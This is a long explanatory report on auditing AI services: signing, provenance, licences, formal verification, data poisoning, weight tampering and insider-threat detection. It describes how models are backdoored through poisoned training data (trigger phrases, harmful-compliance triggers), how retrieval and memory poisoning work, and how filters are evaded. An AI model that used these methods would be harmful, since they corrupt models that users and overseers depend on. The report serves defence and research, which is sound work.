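The signer can use an ordinary secret key or the "keyless" method that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. Keyless signing uses Sigstore, a free public service. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a temporary key and records the signature in a public log. The signer has no long-lived key for a thief to steal, but a thief who takes over the account can also sign.

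To check a model, the user states whose signature to expect, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under their own name. The software then verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

A match proves that somebody who controlled the expected key or account signed exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the person was honest or that the training data was clean. The files may also be unsafe to load, because a signed pickle file can still run a program.

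### What build records add

A signature doesn't say how the files came about. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework for recording that. Its build levels describe how hard it would be to forge the record:

- **Level 0** makes no promises.
- **Level 1** requires a provenance record that says who or what built the software, by which process and from which main inputs. The record may be unsigned, so it helps with honest mistakes but is easy to forge.
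- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service, which writes and signs the record itself. A developer can no longer simply edit it.
- **Level 3** requires the service to keep builds separate from each other and to keep its signing key away from the steps that developers control. An attacker who takes over one build should then be unable to forge its record or interfere with another.

Someone then has to compare the record with what they expected. If the official release should come from the company's main code repository but the record lists a private copy as the source, the user should reject the release even though the signature is valid.

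None of the levels measures the quality of the code. The inference engines with the ShadowMQ flaw could have met Level 3, and their records would have accurately described the vulnerable source. For models, a record can name the training script and the hash of the dataset. Training doesn't repeat exactly, so an auditor can't confirm the record by retraining the model and has to trust the service that wrote it.

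ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the developer site GitHub, suggests storing signatures, build records and bills of materials in one common format. This would let software check all three before it loads a model.

### Missing licences and incomplete ingredient lists

Auditors also have to check whether a provider is allowed to use the components of its service. Licence terms often get lost between dataset, model and application. Suppose a dataset's licence forbids commercial use. A developer trains a model on it and publishes the model without mentioning the restriction, and a company then sells an application built on the model. The company's compliance software checks only the model's licence, so it misses the restriction.

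*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. Hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they gave were wrong. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) followed licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive terms by publishing the application under a more permissive licence.

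These figures count missing terms, not all of which are breaches of the law. Courts haven't settled whether a dataset's licence binds someone who only uses a model trained on it. The studies show that the licence on a model's page is weak evidence for an audit, and that the auditor should trace it back to the training data.

Bills of materials have gaps as well. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation*, ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects. The lists disagreed, and all four tools left out dependencies. These tools work mainly from files in which developers declare the packages they use, so they wouldn't list code pasted in from another project. An auditor can run two generators and investigate the differences, but this won't reveal a component that both miss. Scanning a finished model can't recover the list of its training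 datasets, so that part of an AI bill of materials depends on the developer's records.

### AI models as code auditors

People can't read all the code behind a large AI service, but AI models can now read much of it. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average.

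AI models have since improved quickly. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, the share that language models found rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). CyberGym's main test gives the model a description of the flaw, so the task is easier than searching unfamiliar code without a hint.

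Anthropic has also searched widely used open-source software for unknown flaws. According to its public dashboard, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The false alarm rate is low for a search of this kind, but the firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six. There is no sign that they chose those at random, so the rate for the rest could be quite different.

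Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the "confirmed" figure also includes duplicates and real flaws that the software's maintainers decided not to fix. The models do not always judge severity well. As of May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

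The most detailed criticism comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 1,654 marked as duplicates. It credited Anthropic with finding 442 published vulnerabilities and knew of attackers using only two of them. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Some of those 19 may still describe ordinary bugs, but the results fall short of any expectation that 94% of reports would be useful.

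Part of the difference may be that maintainers now receive reports that nobody has checked. Anthropic has sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers with a warning that they may include false alarms. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the company's new OSS Scanner, which does the same for projects that sign up. Maintainers get the reports sooner this way, but volunteers then have to check them.

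Repairing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them. At the end of November, Anthropic counted 629 confirmed repairs among 5,087 reported vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is nearly three times the 217 in the ledger four weeks earlier, so either the ledger left out many repairs or maintainers made many in November. By either count, most of the reported flaws had no confirmed repair. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it can change the code itself. A provider that buys an AI code audit should therefore also budget for people to check and repair what it finds.

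### Proving that software has no crashes

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws with a mathematical proof about the code, whereas finding 6,009 flaws doesn't show that none are left. Somebody writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do, and a mathematical description of the computer it runs on. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

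Until recently, formal verification took too much labor for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines.

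A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes, but it can try only some of the possible inputs. Claude turned each of a set of existing fuzz tests into a specification and proved that the compiled program would not crash on any input up to a set size. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs in the process, including a memory error in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof covers the repaired version, and a company running an older copy gets no assurance from it.

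EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes other limits of the proofs. They cover only 239 starting points in the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most AI services run on x86 or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. The test programs also run one task at a time, so the proofs don't cover errors that appear only when several tasks overlap.

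A program that never crashes can still be insecure. For example, an access check that admits everyone can run without crashing, and the ShadowMQ flaws don't depend on a crash because pickle was working as designed. Proofs of this kind are most useful for the memory errors in the table of server vulnerabilities, and much less useful for missing sign-in or weak separation between customers.

Google DeepMind has proved stronger properties of a single library. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal, compiled for Arm processors. Their proofs show, among other things, that users can authenticate each other and that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions.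 In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof covering a whole Linux program for x86 processors.

The checker can't detect whether the specification matches what its author intended. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of them, although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one. An AI model could satisfy such a specification and still produce the wrong program.

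An auditor who receives a proof can leave its millions of lines to the proof checker and review the specification instead. The auditor should also confirm that the program on the server has the same hash as the program in the proof, because the proof does not cover a new version compiled later.

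## Experiments on the integrity of training and runtime data

A program can match its specification exactly and still give bad answers if somebody has tampered with the data it depends on. Researchers usually study this by attacking their own models. They plant harmful records in the training or runtime data, then measure how the model behaves and which checks detect the tampering.

### How an outsider can reach a training set

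Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so in practice.

The first attack affects image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put new images at the old addresses. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60, and between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets for $1,000.

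The second way to poison training data uses the official copies of Wikipedia, which many developers train on. The copying software works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. Moderators may revert the edit within the hour, but it stays in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below those figures.

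Hashes stop the first attack. The maintainer publishes a hash of every image, and the downloading software discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them. But websites also resize and re-encode images for ordinary reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals, so a developer who required a match would have lost most of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a different image that still matches.

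Hashes don't prevent the second attack, because the copy Wikipedia releases already contains the malicious edit. Wikipedia could better defend against it by copying articles in random order, or by including an edit only after moderators have had time to revert it.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the data that an attacker controlled, which made large models look fairly safe because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to write.

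The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, so larger models got more text, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

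The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. For the largest model, which had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A limit on the share of bad data, such as the 5% in China's standard, therefore does not protect against this kind of attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

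The figure of 250 may not hold for other backdoors or larger models. The researchers chose gibberish output because it is easy to measure, but it is a very simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent leak files might need many more examples. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards. The researchers also did not check whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, the model learned to switch to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

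Medical misinformation is harder to spot than gibberish. Alber and colleagues tested its effect on language models in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, where the team works, they put AI-written falsehoods into the Pile, a popular training dataset. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, but the usual medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase in harmful completions at 4.8%. That is a modest added risk for any one user, but across a popular service it would mean many more harmful answers a day.

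Alber's team also built a screen that checks the model's answers rather than its training data. It compares the medical relationships stated in an answer, such as which drug treats which disease, with a knowledge graph, which is a database of established relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. These figures imply that about one alert in five was false. The share of false alerts would be higher in a real service, where harmful answers are rarer than in the test. The screen also depends on a record of the correct relationships, and most fields have a far less thorough one than medicine.

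### When clean data makes poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where adding clean data strengthens the effect of poisoned data, though it would be expected to dilute that effect or at worst make no difference.

In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, went on answering in English. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Three other experiments gave similar results:

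| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading script | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled images of digits | Mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

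Training on the poisoned lists for as many steps still produced no German, so extra training time doesn't explain the main result. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the prompts.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the model with an ambiguity. Every one of them involves both a number task and the name Michael, so the German habit could belong to either. Training tends to attach it to the task, and an ordinary chat with Michael contains no number task. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the habit that appears when someone mentions Michael:

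L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 76%. If the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones (q = 0), L stays at 3% however many are added.

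So a developer could buy a small dataset, train a test model on it, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after merging it with the company's own data. It isn't clear how often this would happen. The language experiments used two small models and poisoned data made for the purpose, and did not include training from scratch. Souly's backdoors did not depend on clean data in this way.

Screening has other gaps. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass safety screening. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses an AI model to screen a fine-tuning dataset by judging, for each record, whether training on many like it would make a model misbehave more broadly. This suits records that are harmful in themselves, but it is less likely to catch records like the number lists, which look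 harmless and become harmful only in combination with others.

### Defending a training set, step by step

No single check covers all of these attacks, but a developer can combine several:

1. **Record where each item came from and when.** This has to happen during collection, because a web page may change the next day.
2. **Hash and sign each version of the dataset.** From then on, nobody can alter it unnoticed.
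3. **Compare each new snapshot with the last one.** A list of added, removed and changed records draws attention to a source that has suddenly grown or a site that has changed hands.
4. **Filter, then test the whole mixture.** After the usual filters, the developer trains a small model on a sample of the combined data, not on each source alone. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing tags and templates that identify a source, since these can act as triggers, but they haven't tested the idea.
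5. **Trace bad behaviour back to records.** If a model misbehaves, the developer looks for the data that taught it to.
6. **Retrain from a known good state.** The developer removes the records and goes back to a checkpoint from before the model saw them.

The fifth step naturally starts with the records of origin. If a trigger phrase appears only on pages from one website, a text search may be enough. When there is no such phrase, developers can compare gradients. The gradient of a training record is the change to the model's weights that learning from it would cause. A harmful answer also has a gradient, and training records whose gradients point in much the same direction are suspect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this method to models that started giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure code. This case is difficult because the training records and the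 harmful answers have no subject in common.

Retraining is the most reliable remedy but the most expensive. If the poison entered at the start, the developer may have to repeat the entire training run. Continuing to train on clean data costs less, but Souly's experiments suggest that it works slowly and unevenly. Either way, the developer needs to have kept the old datasets and checkpoints and to know which ones predate the poison.

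A customer who wants to know what data a model was trained on could ask for a proof of training data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer fixes its random numbers in advance and keeps the data and checkpoints, and a verifier tests whether these are consistent with each other. One test relies on models temporarily performing unusually well on text they have just been trained on.

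Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, without revealing the data, but they require a great deal of computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving each training step took about 15 minutes for an image network with 10 million weights. Language models are often thousands of times larger and train for many thousands of steps. A valid proof also doesn't rule out poisoned data, because it only confirms that the developer trained on the dataset.

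### Documents that the model looks up

An attacker who can edit the documents a model looks up can change its answers without waiting for the next training run. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time with five planted passages per question. Later attacks needed only one passage.

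Hashes are useful for an internal collection such as the staff handbook. The personnel department signs each approved version, and the search software indexes only passages that match it. Open web pages have no approved version to compare with, so the service has to assess the text itself.

Kumar and Sahaym ran several published filters on four document collections, using an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. The cost in lost documents and time varied enormously:

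| Filter | What it looks for | Harmless documents blocked | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that is unusually hard to predict | 0.3% | 0.5 seconds |
| Duplicate check | Copies and near copies | 3.9% | Under 1 millisecond |
| RAGDefender | Groups of suspiciously similar documents | 5.7% | 0.02 seconds |
| RAGuard | Uneven text, odd similarity to the question | 9.8% | 0.5 seconds |
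| DRS | Unusual numerical representations | 10.3% | Under 1 millisecond |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Clusters of similar documents | 24.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Contradiction check | Documents that disagree with each other | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

When a filter blocks a document, the assistant answers without it and usually nothing raises an alarm. A filter that removes 42% of the harmless documents could therefore do more damage than a rare attack. The target for DRS is to block 1% of harmless documents, but it blocked ten times as many.

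The detection rates are even less certain. Much of the poison in published tests shares a telltale feature that comes from how researchers construct it and that real attackers have no reason to include. When Kumar and Sahaym removed that feature from PoisonedRAG's passages, 93% of the passages still reached the filter, and the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. In another test, they changed the poison, and their own experimental filter missed 98.6% of it. The filter still scored most poisoned documents higher than clean ones, but the scores had shifted below the threshold for blocking. With a new threshold that blocked 5% of harmless documents, the filter missed 32% of the poison.

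Twelve of the 21 published evaluations examined gave no false positive rate for the threshold in use. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduced RAGDefender, reports that the filter cut the attack's success rate to as little as 4% in one test. A buyer would want to see that figure alongside the 5.7% of harmless documents lost, and would also want the success rate for poison that doesn't resemble the test set.

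Newer attacks also weaken other defences. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested four defences. One, supplying extra correct passages, cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate to as little as 1%. But against another of the four, the paper's own two attacks still succeeded 74% and 79% of the time on one dataset.

### Stored memories and system prompts

Some agents keep notes from one session and read them in the next, so a false note can influence the agent long after the conversation or web page that planted it is gone. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes MINJA, an earlier attack that stored false notes in over 95% of attempts. In most tests, the notes then produced the behaviour the attacker wanted over 70% of the time. According to the paper, these results came largely from idealised conditions. Ordinary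 content filters failed against MINJA because its messages looked reasonable.

A hash is little help here because the agent wrote the false note itself, with permission. Storing the origin of each note with it, such as the user, web page or tool that supplied the information, is more useful. If a page later proves malicious, the provider can find and delete every note that came from it. The origin also matters when the agent decides what to store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier research for assuming that attackers have direct access to the agent or its memory, when they could get false information stored through the agent's tools.

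*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on an agent's memory, and that agents which readily store and recall notes do better on long tasks but are easier to poison. *MemPoison* (2026) tested defences that inspect a note before the agent saves it. These defences performed much worse against attacks more complex than a plainly false note, such as those that spread the harm over several notes or made it depend on a later situation. Each of these notes can look harmless on its own, like the number lists in Clarke's experiments.

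System prompts are much easier to protect. There is only one approved text, it changes rarely, and software can compare the hash of the prompt in use with the approved hash whenever the application starts and at intervals afterwards. This check should cause almost no false alarms. If the application inserts the date or the user's name, the developers should hash the template before inserting them. The check can't detect a bad instruction that somebody approved.

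### Weights in memory

Checking a model file before loading it does not protect the model from changes once it is in memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. The attack produced only eight flips, but one was enough to cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. A flip does the most harm in the part of a weight that sets its scale. In the common 16-bit format, a flip there can turn 0.5 into 32,768.

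Nvidia advised switching on error correction (ECC), which uses about 6% of the memory for extra check bits. ECC repairs one wrong bit in a small block and detects two, but three can go undetected or cause it to change a correct bit. This protection was enough while bit flips were rare. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *GPUThor* how to cause between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia cards with ECC off. On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which disabled the card until it was reset. They also gained full control of the machine.

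Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, told its members that the GPUThor attack had no CVE number, the usual label for a known vulnerability. An auditor who only checks a provider's systems against the public CVE list would therefore miss it.

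The attacker has to run programs on the same card or machine as the victim. The four cards in the GPUThor tests are workstation models with a different type of memory from the chips in most large AI data centres, so the results don't show that those chips are vulnerable. ECC is still worth having, partly because the card counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise in that count is a good reason to investigate.

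Providers can also test the weights directly. The tool in *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) sends the model a fixed test input after each user's request and before releasing the answer. It then compares the numbers in the model's last layer with a stored copy from the clean model. In tests, it detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all multi-bit flips, and added between 1% and 7.7% to the running time. It can repair damaged weights over 100 times faster than reloading the model. The comparison works only if the test calculation gives exactly the same result each time, which isn't always guaranteed on busy servers.

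*SILK* (Qi, Jiang et al., 2026) proposes building the check into the chip. Software hides secret check bits in the least important digits of the weights. The chip verifies each piece as it arrives from memory and releases no results until a whole segment has passed. For a model with half a billion weights, this slightly reduced accuracy and added 0.41% to the time needed to read them, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional method. But SILK is a simulated design, so providers can't use it on the chips they already own.

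Memory also holds intermediate results that many requests share, such as those for a common system prompt. One flipped bit there could affect every request that reuses them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes storing a checksum for each block and checking it before reuse. The check would miss a flip that happened just after it, and would probably add more time on ordinary servers than on the machine in the experiments. In April 2026 the researchers offered a patch to the maintainers of vLLM, the inference software, who declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current use. GPUThor became public four months later. The maintainers' view is still reasonable for a provider that runs only its own programs on its graphics cards, but less so for one that rents time on them to outside customers.

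## Experiments on detecting abnormal access

A hash shows when someone has changed a model file, but it can't detect copying, which leaves the file unchanged. To prevent theft, a provider has to limit who can read the file and notice when someone with permission uses it unusually.

### Controls on who gets in

Authentication establishes who is asking for access, for example by checking a person's password and hardware key or a program's certificate. Authorisation then determines what that person or program may do. Under role-based access, permissions depend on a person's job, so every data curator can edit the same datasets. Attribute-based rules also depend on the circumstances, so an engineer might be able to read a dataset only while working on its project and using a company laptop.

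Roles are easier to audit because the auditor can read one list of permissions for each job, but those lists tend to grow. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes broad role-based permissions as a problem that modern sign-in systems don't automatically solve.

The post also criticises API keys that stay valid for months. Such a key works for anyone who has it, and people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. A token that expires after fifteen minutes gives a thief much less time. Some systems also require the program to sign each request with its own secret key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

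For the riskiest actions, a provider can require a second person's approval. It might combine these controls as follows:

| Asset | Routine access | Credentials | Actions that need two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Inference software reads them; no person does | Tokens valid for minutes, on approved machines only | Copying the file elsewhere, replacing it |
| Training data | Curators edit their own sources; training software reads the result | Tokens limited to one dataset | Releasing a new version |
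| Logs | Services add entries; security staff search them | Separate accounts for writing and reading | Deleting entries, opening full prompts |

Two-person approval works only if the second person reads the request. NIST describes attacks in which criminals send sign-in prompts to a user's phone until the user accepts one. An AI agent that constantly asks for permission can also lead people to approve requests without reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for rare actions.

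### How behaviour analytics scores an account

Permissions can't stop people from misusing access they need for their work. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) searches the logs for this misuse. For example, it might flag a service account that normally reads 2 GB of files a day to build a search index but reads 400 GB one day.

1. **Events.** The storage system logs every read, with the account, file, size and time.
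2. **Features.** Software turns the events into a few numbers per account, such as gigabytes read per day, refused requests and new destinations.
3. **Baseline.** From the past 90 days, it learns the typical value of each number and how much it varies.
4. **Score.** It measures how far today's value is from the typical one.
5. **Threshold.** It compares the score with a limit that the security team has set.
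6. **Alert.** If the score is over the limit, an analyst gets the account's name, the score and the events behind it.
7. **Feedback.** The analyst records whether the cause was harmless. If it was an attack, the team removes that day from the baseline so that the software doesn't learn it as normal.

A common score is the z-score, the distance from the average in units of the usual variation. Data volumes vary by multiples, so it helps to take logarithms first:

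z = (log₁₀ x − m) / s

Here x is today's volume, m is the average of the logarithms of past volumes, and s is their standard deviation. If s is 0.2, the volume on most days stays within a factor of about 1.6 of the typical 2 GB, and the 400 GB day scores (2.60 − 0.30) / 0.2 = 11.5, far above a typical limit of 3.

The score depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose the account rebuilds the whole index on the first of each month, as similar accounts sometimes do. With the same s throughout, the results are:

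| Comparison for the 400 GB day | Typical volume | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The account's ordinary days | 2 GB | 11.5 |
| The same account on the first of earlier months | 380 GB | 0.1 |
| Similar accounts on a day when none is rebuilding | 3 GB | 10.6 |
| Similar accounts on a day when all are rebuilding | 300 GB | 0.6 |

Seasonal baselines and peer groups prevent a monthly false alarm, but a thief who knows the schedule can copy the files on rebuild day, so the team should also check where the data goes. A thief could also take an extra 2 GB a day. Each day's total of 4 GB would score only 1.5, but the thief would have 400 GB after 200 days. A running total over several months would reveal this, unless the baseline had risen along with it.

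A limit of 3 isn't especially strict. Even if volumes followed a bell curve exactly, 5,000 accounts would produce about seven false alerts a day, and real logs contain more extreme days than a bell curve predicts.

Most products combine several features. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a design that flags a person's first use of a device or dataset, or work at an hour when that person almost never works. For service accounts, it looks for new connections between programs and new destinations outside the network. It also applies an isolation forest to hourly activity. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and treats records that are isolated after few splits as unusual.

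### The CERT datasets and their invented employees

Companies rarely share logs of staff activity, so researchers usually test their detectors on the CERT insider threat datasets from Carnegie Mellon University. Software used random sampling to generate the sign-ins, emails, web visits, file access and storage device use of fictional employees, and the datasets' makers added a few insiders who follow attack scenarios. Releases include r4.2, r5.2 and r6.2.

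Classical methods count each user's events per day or session and look for outliers. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's own detector, reports that published false positive rates on this data are often around 1%. Newer methods also use the order of events or the text of the logs. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to analyse the logs and combines their answers by weighted voting. It matched or beat earlier methods on r4.2 and r5.2 in accuracy, precision (the share of alerts that are real) and detection rate.

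Accuracy means little when malicious activity is rare. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) combines a graph of related activities with a model of their order. Its training data from r5.2 contained 146,721 normal sequences and 84 malicious ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.94% accurate on that data.

The datasets also make detection look easier than it is. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that random sampling makes ordinary behaviour far more predictable than it is in a large company, so false positive rates on these datasets are probably too low. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the datasets lack unusual sign-in patterns, thefts in which the insider gathers data in stages, and the chat threads, support tickets and code reviews of a modern office. Because the datasets never change, researchers may have tuned their methods to the same few attacks for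 years.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) suggests how much the test data matters. The system scored lower on r4.2 than on an office simulation that its developers built. The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of "real" data, but r4.2 is synthetic too. Moving to a real company would be a larger change than moving from one simulation to another.

### A test on Google's own logs

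Google has used software called Facade since 2018 to find accounts that outsiders have taken over and staff who misuse their access. When someone opens a document, database table or internal website, Facade describes the person by job type, length of employment and colleagues, which it infers from meetings, code reviews and the management structure. It describes the item by who has opened it before. A neural network converts both descriptions into lists of numbers and measures the distance between them. The greater the distance, the more suspicious the access.

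The developers had too few real attacks to train on, so they made artificial ones by swapping. If Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a sales table, the software pairs Alice with the sales table and Bob with the chip design. The network learns to tell the real pairs from the swapped ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this ranks events by a quantity called lift:

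lift = P(action | context) / P(action)

Suppose one event in 10,000 across the company involves a certain chip design, but among hardware engineers the rate is one in 100. The lift for engineers is then 100, and Facade ignores an engineer who opens the design. If the rate for the advertising team is one in a million, the team's lift is 0.01 and the same action looks suspicious. Rarity alone doesn't make opening a document suspicious.

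To test the system, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks under supervision looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Their targets included AI research, such as unpublished papers and model weights. They used their existing permissions and chose their own methods. Investigators matched 980 events in the logs to these attacks and hid them among the company's normal activity, which is about 10 billion events a year after removing repeated events.

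The most suspicious attack event ranked within the top 0.0003% of events. Google's logs contain about 27 million such events a day, so up to about 80 others could rank above it daily. To find attacks on three of the four targets, analysts would have had to check one event in 10,000, or about 2,700 a day.

Facade therefore also ranks people by their activity over the past week. It groups similar actions and counts only the most suspicious one in each group, so opening the same page 500 times adds little. With ten people to investigate a day, analysts would have found three or four of the fifteen attackers, assuming they always recognise an attacker they investigate. The false positive rate was below 0.01% of the workforce per day, as it would be for any method that picks ten people from over 100,000, so the number of attackers found is more informative.

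This is still much stronger evidence than a result on CERT data, because the harmless activity was real. Facade also found several previously unknown malicious events in its first weeks of use. At the strictest settings, a year-old model did about as well as a new one. Facade can't catch people who steal files they would normally work with, so Google relies on other defences for those cases.

### Customers who copy a model through its API

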